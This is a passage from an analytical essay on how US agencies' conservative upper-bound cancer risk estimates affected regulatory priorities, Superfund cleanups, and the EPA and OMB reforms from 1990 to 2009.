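Real risk calculations are often more complicated than a product of lognormal factors, so Cullen also examined five published analyses that used Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, a computer draws a value at random from the distribution of each factor, calculates the risk, and repeats the process many times to build a distribution of possible risks. Cullen compared the estimate an assessor would get by using high percentiles of the inputs with the whole simulated distribution. Conservatism compounded dramatically in some cases and had a less notable effect in others.

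Two case studies in the National Research Council report also differed. One was a Monte Carlo analysis of a coal-fired power plant, covering uncertainty in both exposure and potency. EPA's estimate was only at the 83rd percentile, and the 95th percentile was 2.5 times higher. There was about a 1 percent chance that the risk was more than ten times EPA's estimate. If the distribution was roughly lognormal, these numbers imply that EPA's estimate was 1.2 to 1.5 times the mean.

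In the other study, of butadiene, the "reasonable worst-case risk" was about 1.5 in 1,000, which is 67 times lower than EPA's estimate of about 1 in 10 for the most exposed person. The study used a different model of butadiene's potency from EPA's. The Council pointed out that nobody could therefore say at what percentile EPA's estimate lay, and the gap does not measure compounding.

Neither study separated uncertainty from variability, so the 83rd percentile for the power plant is neither the share of neighbours whose risk was below EPA's estimate nor the probability that a particular neighbour's risk was below it. The power plant study also covered only uncertainty about the numbers in the models. It is good evidence that EPA's inputs did not always compound into an extreme estimate, but it did not test whether the cancer model itself exaggerated the risk.

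### Correlated, neutral and missing factors

Bogen's formula assumes that the factors are independent, that the assessor sets all of them high, and that none is missing. The table shows what happens to an estimate from three lognormal factors, each with a σ of 1, when one of these assumptions is wrong.

| Case | Percentile of the estimate | Estimate as a multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent factors, all at the 95th percentile | 99.8 | 31 |
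| The logarithms of each pair have a correlation of 0.5 | 97.8 | 6.9 |
| The logarithms of each pair have a correlation of −0.25 | 99.997 | 66 |
| One factor is at its mean | 98.6 | 9.9 |
| One factor is at its median | 97.1 | 6.0 |
| The assessor leaves out a fourth factor with a median of 1 and a σ of 1 | 99.3 | 19 |
| The assessor leaves out a fourth factor with a median of 10 and a σ of 1 | 91 | 1.9 |

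Positive correlation weakens compounding because high values of the factors tend to occur together. The National Research Council gave the example of two parts of a nuclear plant that are both missing a washer because the same new worker assembled them. If the logarithms of the factors are perfectly correlated, the product of the 95th percentiles is the 95th percentile of the product.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. A person's dose from drinking water is the amount they drink divided by their body weight, and heavier people tend to drink more. An assessor who combines a very high water intake with a very low body weight therefore describes someone even rarer than the formula suggests. EPA's 1997 conditions for Monte Carlo analyses required analysts to discuss and account for any moderate or strong correlation between inputs.

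Neutral inputs reduce the exaggeration but do not necessarily remove it. An input set at its mean adds nothing to the overstatement of the mean risk, and one set at its median offsets some of the overstatement from the others. Defenders of EPA argued that its assessments mixed cautious, neutral and insufficiently cautious assumptions. But Finkel acknowledged in his National Academies appendix that EPA tended to present its estimates as 95th percentiles when they combined several 95th-percentile inputs, and that the results might be more conservative than the 95th percentile even if some other inputs were less cautious.

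A factor left out of an assessment changes the distribution of the true risk but not the assessor's estimate. If the factor is as likely to lower the risk as to raise it, the distribution is wider, and an estimate that seemed to be at the 99.8th percentile is at the 99.3rd. If the factor usually raises the risk, as an overlooked route of exposure does, the estimate may be much less cautious than it looks. In the last row, a missing factor that typically raises the risk tenfold removes almost all the overstatement. A critic who counts only the cautious steps in an assessment can therefore exaggerate how far the estimate exceeds the true risk.

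Adding upper bounds exaggerates risk much less than multiplying them does. EPA adds them when it combines the cancer risks from several chemicals at one site. The agency's staff cited a 1997 study by Cogliano, who found that as the number of chemicals grows, the sum of their upper bounds becomes increasingly improbable as an estimate of the total risk. But the sum was only 2 to 5 times the central estimates of the total. The exaggeration in a sum is a weighted average of the exaggeration for each chemical, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the risk from each chemical is lognormal and the assessor uses its true 95th percentile, the sum is at most 3.9 times the expected total risk, however many chemicals there are.

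## Did high estimates misdirect spending? The evidence from 1986 onward

Upper bounds can exaggerate some risks far more than others, but that does not show that an agency ever spent money on the wrong hazard because of them. A researcher could test this by replacing the upper bounds in a set of real decisions with means, keeping everything else the same, and seeing which decisions change. A hazard might drop below the level of risk at which the agency acts, or it might swap places with another hazard in the agency's ranking. Only a swap would be the misordering that Nichols and Zeckhauser warned about. If hazards drop below the threshold but stay in the same order, the agency can undo the effect by lowering the threshold.

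Most of the studies that critics cite instead compare what different rules cost per life saved. The costs vary enormously, possibly because upper bounds misled the agencies. But they could also vary because Congress wrote stricter laws for some hazards, because the public feared some hazards more, or because some hazards were more expensive to control.

Dioxin shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991), Richard Belzer, an economist at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), noted that Congress singled out dioxins in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. He thought it did so largely because EPA had published a very high potency figure for one of them, which many scientists considered a gross overestimate. His explanation is plausible, but he was guessing at Congress's motive. Dioxin was already notorious as a contaminant of Agent Orange,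 and public fear could have led Congress to do the same thing.

### Cost per life saved

The best-known comparison is *A Review of the Record* (1986) by John Morrall, another OMB economist. Morrall collected 44 rules that agencies had issued, proposed or rejected since 1967 and calculated each one's cost per life saved. The table gives some examples from the full list, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*.

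| Rule | Status in 1986 | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer steering columns in cars | Issued | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Trihalomethanes in drinking water | Issued | 322 | $300,000 |
| Asbestos in workplaces (1972) | Issued | 396 | $7.4 million |
| Arsenic in workplaces | Issued | 11.7 | $92.5 million |
| Benzene from maleic anhydride plants | Rejected | 0.029 | $820 million |
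| Formaldehyde in workplaces | Proposed | 0.01 | $72 billion |

Among the rules agencies had issued or proposed, the median cost per life saved was $37.6 million for rules to prevent cancer and $500,000 for safety rules. Morrall concluded that $1 billion could save 27 lives through cancer rules or 2,000 through safety rules, if similar opportunities still existed.

In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, objected that the table included rules that had never taken effect, and that Morrall had changed the agencies' risk estimates and discounted future lives.

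Her first objection is that agencies had rejected or only proposed all 11 of the most expensive rules, so companies did not have to spend anything on them. Morrall had already left the rejected rules out of his comparison between cancer and safety rules. Leaving out the proposed ones as well cuts the average cancer rule's cost per life saved from $4.8 billion to $42 million. But the median falls only to $27 million, still 54 times the median for safety rules.

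Discounting makes a bigger difference to the median. Morrall counted a life saved as worth 10 percent less with each year of delay. Preventing an accident saves a life at once, while reducing exposure to a carcinogen may save one decades later. If the cancers take 20 years to appear, discounting makes a cancer rule look about 7 times as expensive per life, and if they take 30 years, about 17 times. Without discounting, the 54-fold gap would shrink to 8-fold in the first case and 3-fold in the second.

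Hugh Conway of OSHA made the same complaint in a 1987 letter, available on the Cato Institute's website, writing that discounting would inevitably favour safety rules. Morrall replied that many more people would quit smoking if a puff could kill them instantly instead of 30 or 40 years later. John Donohue defended discounting against Heinzerling in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (1999).

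The changes to the risk estimates bear most directly on upper bounds. Morrall used a middle estimate, or the one that seemed most reliable, where an agency had relied on the highest of several. In 12 cases he took an estimate from published research instead. He also reduced the estimated benefits of some safety rules, often by assuming that a rule would prevent half of the accidents instead of all of them. The formaldehyde figure was particularly controversial. OSHA had based its estimate on rats, which got cancer at the highest dose, and had set aside the results from mice, which were not statistically significant. Conway said combining positive and negative results diluted the risk estimate, and Morrall answered that leaving out the negative ones was bound to bias it upwards.

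Morrall (2003), in *Saving Lives*, replied that most of the specific criticisms in the law journals came from mistakes and misrepresentations. He extended the list to 76 rules issued up to 2001 and again found that cancer rules cost more per life saved than rules on safety or heart disease.

Even if Morrall was right, his figures do not show that upper bounds caused the imbalance. By his estimates, cancer rules cost far more per life saved than safety rules, even though he thought those estimates still exaggerated how many lives the cancer rules would save. An agency that ranked rules by these figures would have put safety rules first, and replacing the remaining upper bounds with means would only have widened the gap. The case that upper bounds distorted the ranking is stronger if Heinzerling was right. Without discounting, and with the agencies' own risk estimates, a typical cancer rule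 may have looked little worse than a typical safety rule. Exaggerating the cancer risk by a factor of 5 or 10 could then have reversed the order.

Morrall himself blamed the statutes for much of the difference. Safety laws generally called for "reasonable" or "practicable" rules, while laws on carcinogens called for absolute or nearly absolute protection. A regulator following one of the carcinogen laws has to issue expensive rules however accurately scientists estimate the risk.

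The table also shows the outcome of a case from *The Perils of Prudence*. In 1984, EPA rejected a rule for maleic anhydride plants after correcting its inflated estimates of their benzene emissions. The early estimates took up staff time that could have gone to other work, but they did not lead to a wasteful regulation.

### EPA's priorities and public opinion

EPA made its own comparison in *Unfinished Business* (1987). About 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained under existing controls, with separate rankings for cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems and economic damage. EPA was putting a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks, which the staff generally considered medium or low risks. It was doing much less about indoor radon and other indoor air pollution, which they considered high risks. Overall,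 the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the staff's rankings.

A problem may rank low because EPA's spending has already reduced its risk, and cutting that spending would then be a mistake. But the mismatch between the rankings and the spending is evidence against the simple story that high risk estimates determined the budget. EPA's staff already believed that radon was more dangerous than most of the problems on the list, yet the agency did little about it, partly because it had hardly any legal power over the air inside homes.

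EPA's Science Advisory Board reviewed the exercise in *Reducing Risk* (1990). The board urged the agency to put its effort where it could reduce risk the most and to take damage to ecosystems as seriously as damage to health.

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, described cautious risk estimates as one of several causes in a cycle. In his account, the public fears certain hazards, Congress responds with strict and detailed laws, and agencies fill gaps in the science with cautious assumptions. The resulting high estimates frighten the public further. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, with some protection from political pressure, to set priorities across agencies.

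His most famous example, quoted in Viscusi and Hamilton's *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (1997), was a waste dump in New Hampshire. The parties had already cleaned up most of the site and were in court over whether to spend another $9.3 million burning the remaining contaminated soil. Children could already eat small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm, and burning it would have raised that to 245 days. But the site was a swamp where no children played, and nobody was likely to build there.

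The waste in this case came from assuming that children would eat the soil, which anyone could check by looking at the site. The upper confidence limit on potency contributed little. Finkel, who defended upper bounds, had called worst-case exposure assumptions of this kind gratuitous.

### The claim of 60,000 lost lives

The largest estimate of the lives lost to poor priorities came from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues (1995) compared 587 ways of saving lives, including vaccinations, car safety and pollution controls. The cost per year of life saved ranged from less than zero to $99 billion, and controls on toxic substances were the least cost-effective group. Tengs and Graham (1996) then used 185 measures with national data to work out how to save the most lives with the same money. They concluded that the United States could save another 60,200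 lives a year, and Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder".

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) examined where those numbers came from. No agency had proposed the $99 billion measure, a control on chloroform from paper mills. Of the 90 environmental measures in the second study, EPA had put only 11 into effect. Tengs told a Senate committee that the study had assumed no implementation for only 20 of its 185 measures. It must therefore have treated at least 59 environmental measures that the government had never required as partly or fully in effect. The study could then count money that nobody was spending as savings and reallocate it to other measures.

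Tengs replied that, according to experts the researchers had interviewed, companies might have adopted some of these controls voluntarily. Heinzerling thought this unlikely for such expensive measures. She also found duplicates in the first study, which listed controls on arsenic from glass plants at both $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved because two analysts had studied them. Tengs and Graham did not publish which measures they had counted as in effect, so it is unclear how much these problems changed the total.

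Even if the total were exactly right, it would be weak evidence that upper-bound estimates misdirected spending. More than half of the possible gain came from medicine, where nobody used EPA's methods. Moving money between EPA's own programmes accounted for less than 2 percent of the gain, or about 1,200 lives a year at most if the share is the same for lives as for years of life. That is still a serious loss, but misleading risk estimates could explain only part of it, because it includes the effects of every kind of poor choice within EPA.

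### Superfund sites with mean inputs

Hazardous waste sites provide a more direct test, because EPA compares its risk estimate for each site with fixed thresholds. Under guidance from 1991, EPA generally cleaned up a site if the estimated lifetime cancer risk was above 1 in 10,000. If the estimate was between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, its regional officials could order a cleanup but had to explain why.

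Burmaster and Harris had criticised EPA's instructions for these sites in 1993. Viscusi and colleagues went further and recalculated the risks at real sites, using mean values for the concentration of each contaminant, the amount people swallowed and the years they were exposed. For an adult who drinks contaminated groundwater, for example, EPA assumed 2 litres a day for 30 years, while the means were 1.4 litres and 9 years. Those two changes alone lower the estimate by a factor of 4.8.

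Viscusi and Hamilton looked at the highest risk from swallowing soil or groundwater at each of the 67 sites where average concentrations were available.

| | EPA's inputs | Mean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sites above 1 in 10,000 | 94% | 54% |
| Sites between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | 5% | 43% |
| Sites below 1 in a million | 1% | 3% |
| Median risk | 1.9 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 |

Cleanup would therefore have become optional at more than 40 percent of the sites that EPA's method marked for it. EPA might still have cleaned up many of them, by choice or because other laws required it. On the other hand, the researchers changed only the exposure inputs and kept EPA's upper-bound potencies. The median risk with mean exposure inputs is barely above the threshold, so also halving the potencies would have put most of the sites below it.

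This is good evidence that conservative inputs affected which sites qualified for cleanup. It is weaker evidence that they put the sites in the wrong order, because they can push a site over a threshold without changing its rank. Still, EPA seems to have exaggerated the risk more at some sites than at others. Viscusi and Hamilton ran Monte Carlo simulations for 86 sites and found that EPA's estimate was at the 99th percentile of the simulated risks at nearly two-thirds of them, but not at the rest.

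### Counting people and costs

A larger flaw in EPA's rule for choosing sites was that it ignored how many people were exposed. A site with one possible future resident could qualify as easily as a site with thousands of neighbours. Viscusi and Hamilton combined EPA's data with census figures to estimate how many cancers the cleanups would prevent over 30 years. The total for 145 sites was 731, of which 652 were at one Westinghouse plant in Sunnyvale, California, heavily contaminated with PCBs. The median site had 0.017 expected cases.

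The cleanups cost $2.2 billion, or about $3 million per cancer prevented, but this average is low only because of the Westinghouse site. The median cost was $384 million per cancer prevented, and 101 of the 145 cleanups cost more than $100 million per cancer prevented. OMB had never rejected a regulation that cost less than $100 million per life saved.

The next table shows what would happen under other rules for choosing sites. All the estimates use EPA's conservative exposure values.

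| Sites that EPA would clean up | Number | Cost | Cancers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 145 sites, as under the existing policy | 145 | $2.2 billion | 731 |
| Those with a risk of at least 1 in 10,000 | 126 | $2.0 billion | 713 |
| The same, ignoring people who might move onto the site later | 86 | $1.6 billion | 710 |
| Cleanups over $5 million that cost less than $100 million per cancer prevented | 26 | $593 million | 726 |
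| Cleanups over $5 million that cost less than $5 million per cancer prevented | 5 | $72 million | 704 |

EPA could have prevented 96 percent of the cancers with about 3 percent of the money, without changing any of its conservative assumptions about exposure. The upper bounds did not hide the waste, because an official could have multiplied EPA's own risk estimates by the number of people exposed, divided the cost by the result, and seen that most of the cleanups prevented very little cancer.

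Using means instead of upper-bound estimates makes a typical cleanup look even less cost-effective but does not much change where the money should go. With mean exposures, a ten-year delay before cancers appear and a 3 percent discount rate, the median cost per cancer case prevented rises from $384 million to $6.4 billion. On similar assumptions, the most effective 5 percent of the spending prevents more than 99 percent of the cancers. As with lead and benzene in gasoline, the best and worst choices differed too much for the estimation method to change their ranking.

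The total number of cancers also depends less on the conservative inputs than the risk to an individual does. At 99 sites with data on average concentrations, the estimated total falls from 699 to 204 when Viscusi and Hamilton use mean inputs and discount for the ten-year delay. Discounting alone would reduce it to about 520, so the mean inputs account for a factor of 2.5 at most, whereas conservative inputs had raised the average individual risk by a factor of 20. One reason is that the length of each resident's stay matters much less for the total, because if one family moves away after 9 years and another takes its place, the new family drinks the same water.

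### Why EPA chose expensive cleanups

A 1986 law told EPA to prefer remedies that permanently reduced the amount or toxicity of the waste, which usually meant treating it instead of fencing it off or covering it. EPA also had to meet standards from other federal and state programmes. These rules restricted its choices even when it knew of cheaper options. Of the 101 cleanups that cost more than $100 million per cancer prevented, only 14 had an alternative on EPA's list that would have cost $100 million or less per cancer prevented.

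Risk estimates also depended heavily on whether EPA assumed that people would one day live on a site. Richard Hembra of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, told a Senate subcommittee that this was probably the most important decision in estimating exposure (*Risk Assessment Process and Issues*, 1993). At a metal-treating plant in Michigan, EPA first assumed that future residents would drink the shallow groundwater, and found a risk that called for action. When it assumed that the site would stay industrial, it found no significant risk and decided that monitoring and deed restrictions were enough.

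EPA officials defended the residential assumption by arguing that the law favoured permanent solutions and that EPA could not control later land use. State governments often pressed for it too, because a thorough cleanup spared them the long-term cost of maintaining the site. In the national sample, ignoring possible future residents removed 40 sites and $420 million of spending but only three of the expected cancers. A better method would be to multiply the risk to future residents by the probability that anyone moves in.

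Local politics also influenced the decisions. Viscusi and Hamilton studied 130 sites in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* and found that political factors and biases in how people perceive risk largely explained how strict EPA's cleanup targets were. Politics most affected the least efficient cleanups. In their Superfund article, they report that sites in communities with more minority residents were less likely to make the national cleanup list, after allowing for local pollution. Yet cleanups in such places were often a better use of money. Minorities made up an average of 17 percent of the population around all the sites, but at least 32 percent around the large cleanups that cost less than $5 million per cancer prevented.

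### Benefits other than preventing cancer

Some of the spending that prevented little cancer may have had other benefits. About 113,000 people lived within a mile of a site and were exposed to at least one chemical above the level EPA considered safe for illnesses other than cancer. Cleaning up only the sites where preventing a cancer case cost less than $100 million would still have protected more than 100,000 of them. It would have protected ecosystems less well, because only four of the 21 sites where environmental damage was a reason for cleanup fell below that limit.

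Later research found another benefit that the cancer counts had missed. Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti (2011), in *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health*, compared births before and after cleanups in five states. Living within 2 kilometres of a site before its cleanup was associated with a 20 to 25 percent higher risk of birth defects.

Counting cases also raises a question of fairness. *The Superfund Debate*, a review of Hamilton and Viscusi's work in Issues in Science and Technology, objected that this approach gives little weight to a serious danger that affects only a few people. Pollution often spreads slowly through the ground, so a site may have few victims for many years. Ranking sites by expected cancers would leave such pollution in place, even if everyone agreed on the mean risk to each person nearby.

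## Attempts to report more than the upper bound, 1990 to 2009

The White House took up the criticism while researchers were still arguing about whether high risk estimates had wasted money. In 1990 OMB, which reviews major regulations for the President, published a long critique of federal risk assessment in the *Regulatory Program of the United States Government*, an annual volume of planned rules. The critique repeatedly cited Nichols and Zeckhauser and made the same three charges, that risk assessments overstated risks, put priorities in the wrong order and hid value judgements.

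OMB accepted upper bounds for screening but objected when agencies used them to calculate how many cancers a rule would prevent. In a proposed rule on cadmium, for example, OSHA tried seven combinations of data and models. At the less strict of two proposed limits, the estimates ranged from 0 to 153 extra cancers per 10,000 workers. OSHA then estimated the rule's benefits using only one combination, which gave 106.

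OMB added to the argument about ranking by pointing out that the linearized multistage model tends to exaggerate risk most where the best fit shows the least risk. This is because the upper limit exceeds the best fit by far the most when the best-fit curve has no linear term. OMB called these "demonstrably lower risks". That was an overstatement, because one or two extra tumours can be enough to give the best fit a linear term.

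One of its examples was EPA's proposal to limit sewage sludge to protect the person most exposed to it. By OMB's account, the limits would have prevented 0.2 cancers from sludge in landfills and on farmland, but caused 2 by pushing cities to burn it instead. As at Superfund sites, the mistake was failing to count cases, which an official could have done with EPA's usual potency estimates.

In March 1991 the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis invited 15 experts to Boston to review OMB's critique. In *Summary of Workshop to Review an OMB Report on Regulatory Risk Assessment*, Evans, Graham and colleagues (1992) reported that OMB was right that margins of safety were hidden and uneven. But they also reported that OMB had picked examples to suit its argument, ignored reasons why risks might be underestimated, and made scientific errors that a peer review might have caught. They added that OMB never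 named the neglected dangers that deserved the money, or explained how agencies could calculate the expected values it wanted.

### EPA's memoranda of 1992 and 1995

EPA's deputy administrator, Henry Habicht, conceded part of the criticism in February 1992. He wrote in *EPA Memorandum from Henry Habicht* that assessors had often reduced their results to a single number by the time the results reached the decision-maker. People then compared a risk of 1 in a million to an average person with a risk of 1 in a million to the most exposed person as if they were equivalent.

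Habicht told every EPA office to start describing risk in several ways:

- the risk to individuals, both in the middle of the range and at the "high end"
- the risk to groups who are especially exposed or susceptible, if known
- the risk to the whole population, such as the expected number of cases

"High end" meant above about the 90th percentile but no higher than the risk to the most exposed person who actually exists, so assessors could no longer use the term for a worst case that probably applied to nobody. Habicht also reserved the choice of how conservative to be for decision-makers, as Nichols and Zeckhauser had wanted. In May, *Implementing the Deputy Administrator's Risk Characterization Memorandum* (Longest and Diamond, 1992) passed the policy on to the regional staff who handled Superfund sites.

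The new figures described differences in exposure much better than they described uncertainty about potency. In the first section's example, drinking 2 litres a day from a contaminated well for 70 years gives a risk of 20 in a million. With the Superfund exposure values, the risk is about 9 in a million for someone who drinks 2 litres a day for 30 years, and about 2 in a million for someone who drinks the mean intake of 1.4 litres a day for the mean stay of 9 years. Both of these estimates use the same upper-bound potency, so even the "central" one is higher than a true central estimate. Habicht asked assessors to discuss the upper confidence limit and the effect of other assumptions, but did not ask them to replace the limit.

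EPA's administrator, Carol Browner, renewed the policy in March 1995. In her memorandum (EPA 1995), she committed the agency to explaining its assumptions and keeping them within a "zone of reasonableness". She believed that the public expected the agency to err on the side of protection, but did not want its assessments to be "unrealistically conservative". The accompanying *Guidance for Risk Characterization* (EPA 1995) was a light revision of the 1992 version that told assessors to distinguish variability from uncertainty. Browner acknowledged that a memorandum would not change anything by itself, and gave each office until the end of May to draft its own procedures.

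### Two different instructions from Congress

In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, Congress used risk to the most exposed person as a test, but in the Safe Drinking Water Act amendments of 1996 it required a fuller account of risk. The table compares two provisions of the U.S. Code, the air law's test for dropping an industry from EPA's list of polluters and the rules for drinking water limits in *National drinking water regulations*.

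| | Air: dropping an industry from the list | Water: setting a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose risk matters | The person most exposed to any one source | Each population that EPA's estimates cover |
| Estimate required | Whether the lifetime cancer risk may exceed 1 in a million | The expected or central risk, with appropriate upper and lower bounds |
| Role of cost | None | EPA may relax a limit if the benefits do not justify the costs |
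| Risks created by the remedy | Not part of the test | EPA must analyse them and may change the limit to reduce the total risk |

The air test is a reason to use a high estimate of potency, because EPA must find that no source "may cause" a larger risk, and an average estimate would not rule that out. Like EPA's rule for Superfund sites, the test does not depend on how many people are exposed.

The water law came much closer to what Nichols and Zeckhauser had asked for, including a way to deal with trade-offs like the one between lead and benzene. It also requires EPA to identify the main uncertainties and the studies that could resolve them. But EPA has to publish these estimates only "to the extent practicable", and it can choose between an expected and a central risk. For the lognormal risk in the first section, the mean is 7.4 times the median, so EPA could meet the requirement by reporting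 a mean for one chemical and a median for another, and the two figures would not be comparable.

Congress also kept a margin of safety in the water law. EPA first sets a health goal at which no harm is expected, with "an adequate margin of safety", and then sets the enforceable limit as close to that goal as feasible. EPA's usual goal for carcinogens was zero. In 2000 a federal appeals court struck down a zero goal for chloroform, because the law required EPA to use the best available science and EPA had itself concluded that chloroform probably had a safe threshold.

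### OMB's instructions of 2003 and the staff reply

John Graham, one of the organisers of the Boston workshop, became head of OMB's regulatory review office in 2001. OMB (2003) published draft instructions for cost-benefit analysis in February 2003 and the final version, Circular A-4, in September. OMB told agencies that the best estimates of benefits and costs are usually expected values. It also told them to generally assume that society is neutral about risk, so that a 10 percent chance of 100 deaths counts the same as 10 certain deaths. For rules with effects of more than $1 billion a year, it required a formal analysis of the probabilities.

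The circular covered the analysis that accompanies a rule. It did not change the laws under which EPA sets limits or the potency estimates in IRIS. An economist who wanted to estimate the expected number of cancers therefore still had to start from an upper-bound potency and had no distribution from which to calculate a mean.

OMB had also asked the public to comment on how agencies handle risk, and many of the comments criticised EPA. In their 2004 paper, EPA staff replied that high estimates were a reasonable way to carry out laws that protect public health, and that cancer risk estimates were upper bounds, not forecasts of the number of cases. This answers the charge that EPA was misrepresenting its numbers, but does not help an analyst who needs a forecast.

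### The cancer guidelines of 2005

EPA proposed new cancer guidelines in 1996 and finished them in March 2005. They changed almost every step of the calculation:

1. *Weigh the evidence.* Assessors describe it in a short narrative with one of five standard phrases, from "carcinogenic to humans" to "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". They usually do not estimate a risk if the evidence is only "suggestive".
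2. *Convert animal doses to human ones.* The default is now body weight to the power of 3/4, which EPA described as unbiased rather than conservative. It gives estimates a little over half as high as surface area did for rats and mice.
3. *Find the point of departure.* Assessors fit a curve to the tumour data and find the dose that causes, say, 10 percent extra risk. They then take the lower 95 percent confidence limit on that dose.
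4. *Extrapolate to low doses.* If the chemical damages DNA directly, or nobody knows how it causes cancer, they draw a straight line from the point of departure to zero. If there is good evidence that it acts in some other way that does not produce a straight line, they use a threshold method.
5. *Adjust for childhood.* If the chemical causes cancer through mutations and there are no data on how children respond to it, they multiply the risk by 10 for exposure before age 2 and by 3 from age 2 to 16.

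Over a 70-year life with a constant dose, the childhood adjustment raises total risk by a factor of (2 × 10 + 14 × 3 + 54 × 1)/70, or about 1.7. It fills one of the gaps Finkel had complained about, but only for some chemicals.

EPA also stopped relying by default on data from the most sensitive animals. Assessors were to consider all the data and judge how best to represent human risk, for example by pooling several experiments or choosing the most representative one.

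### Why the slope is still an upper bound

For chemicals assessed by straight-line extrapolation, the cancer slope factor is 0.1 divided by the point of departure. If the point of departure is 4.6 milligrams per kilogram per day, the slope factor is 0.1/4.6, or about 0.022.

The next table applies the old and new methods to the tumour counts from the experiment described earlier, in which 50 animals received 10 milligrams per kilogram per day, 50 received 20 milligrams, and 20 of the high-dose animals had tumours. It leaves out the conversion from animals to people.

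| Tumours in the low-dose group | Old slope (q1*) | Best-fit dose for 10% extra risk | Lower limit on that dose | New slope (0.1 / lower limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 0.017 | 9.3 | 5.6 | 0.018 |
| 6 of 50 | 0.023 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 0.022 |
| 7 of 50 | 0.026 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 0.025 |

The new slopes are almost the same as the old ones. They are still upper bounds, partly because they are calculated from a lower limit on the dose that causes a given risk, which gives an upper limit on potency. Using the best-fit dose instead would give slopes of 0.011 to 0.012, about half as large.

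The straight line can raise the risk estimate far more than using the lower limit on the dose does. With five tumours in the low-dose group, the best-fit curve gives a risk of about 1 in a billion at 0.001 milligrams per kilogram per day, while the new slope gives 18 in a million. Replacing the lower limit with the best-fit dose would reduce the slope's estimate only to 11 in a million.

The new method removed one of EPA's reasons for publishing only the upper bound, which was that the best fit was unstable at low doses. The best-fit dose for 10 percent extra risk hardly changes when one or two more animals get tumours, because it lies close to the doses that researchers tested. The 2005 guidelines therefore advised assessors to present the central estimate of this dose with its upper and lower limits, and said it might be appropriate to emphasise the central estimate when ranking chemicals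 or doing the analysis that Circular A-4 required. Nichols and Zeckhauser, and later Finkel, had asked for something similar. But ranking chemicals by this dose compares them at high exposures, and removes only the statistical part of the exaggeration at low exposures.

### The line or the threshold

The threshold method makes a much bigger difference. Assessors divide the point of departure by uncertainty factors, often 10 for the difference between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people, to get a "reference dose" that EPA considers unlikely to cause appreciable harm. If the point of departure is the dose with 10 percent extra risk and the factors multiply to 100, the upper-bound risk at the reference dose would be 0.1/100, or 1 in 1,000, on the straight line. An upper-bound risk of 1 in a million would require a dose a thousand times lower.

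EPA's conclusion about how a chemical causes cancer can change a limit a thousandfold. The guidelines let assessors present both results if each had significant biological support and scientists had not agreed on one. The guidelines also suggested giving a probability for each model "where feasible and appropriate", which would have let officials calculate an expected risk.

A reference dose also does not give a probability of cancer, so nobody can use it to estimate how many cases a rule would prevent or to compare the chemical with one whose risk is estimated with a straight line. EPA acknowledged that economists needed to know how the risk changes above and below the reference dose, and said scientists were still working on methods.

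Critics had expected little from the revision. Gough and Milloy (1996) complained in *EPA's Cancer Risk Guidelines*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the draft kept assumptions that inflated risks and did not explain what evidence could overturn them. They were largely right about chemicals whose risks EPA still extrapolated along a straight line, but they paid too little attention to what could happen when EPA stopped using the straight line for a chemical.

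### OMB's failed bulletin

OMB's *Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (January 2006) would have required agencies across the federal government to give a range of plausible estimates whenever they quantified a risk. For "influential" assessments, those with a clear and substantial effect on important policies or business decisions, agencies would also have had to highlight a central estimate. OMB wanted this estimate to give officials the "expected risk", but its definition allowed either a mean or whatever estimate an agency judged most representative.

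OMB asked the National Academies to review the proposal (Copeland 2008, *OMB and Risk Assessment*). The National Research Council's committee supported the aim of better assessments, but in January 2007 it called the bulletin "fundamentally flawed" and recommended that OMB withdraw it.

The committee had several reasons. OMB had defined risk assessment so broadly that the rules would have covered documents that were only one part of an assessment. It wanted to apply one set of standards to agencies with very different work, including those that assess the safety of engineered structures. *Standards for Risk Assessment*, the chapter on the proposed rules in the National Academies' review, also criticised how the rules treated uncertainty. OMB had not worked out how well agencies were already assessing risk, or how much time and money the new requirements would take. The committee thought OMB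 should set out general principles and leave technical guidance to the agencies. In September 2007 OMB and the White House science office issued a memorandum of general principles, and the bulletin never took effect.

The committee objected mostly to imposing central estimates through vague, uniform rules, and did not reject such estimates in themselves. The outcome is therefore little evidence of whether Nichols and Zeckhauser were right.

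### *Science and Decisions*

EPA then asked the National Research Council how to improve EPA's methods, and a committee that included Finkel wrote *Science and Decisions* (2009) in response. The report recommended that EPA identify the choices an official faces before starting an assessment, and match the depth of the uncertainty analysis to those choices. A full probability distribution is worth the effort only if it might change the decision.

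The committee proposed that EPA replace a default assumption when an alternative was "clearly superior" to it. This standard is easier to meet than the scientific consensus Finkel had wanted in 1994.

The committee also wanted EPA to estimate the probability of harm for illnesses other than cancer, and for carcinogens that EPA had been assessing with the threshold method. Officials could then compare all of these chemicals on one scale.

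Some of the recommendations would have raised estimates. EPA's standard method ignored differences in susceptibility between adults. The committee suggested assuming that someone at the 95th percentile of susceptibility has 25 times the risk of the median person. If susceptibility is lognormal, the average risk is then 6.8 times the median. A risk estimate based on a slope twice the best estimate for a typical person would be less than a third of the population's average risk, if nothing else inflated it. An agency that switched to expected values could therefore get higher estimates for some chemicals.

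### Why full distributions stayed rare

After two decades of reform, officials could expect more information about differences in exposure, but they usually still received a single upper-bound estimate of potency. According to a paper from the Mercatus Center, a research institute that often criticises regulation, the main product of an assessment is typically the upper-bound risk per unit of concentration.

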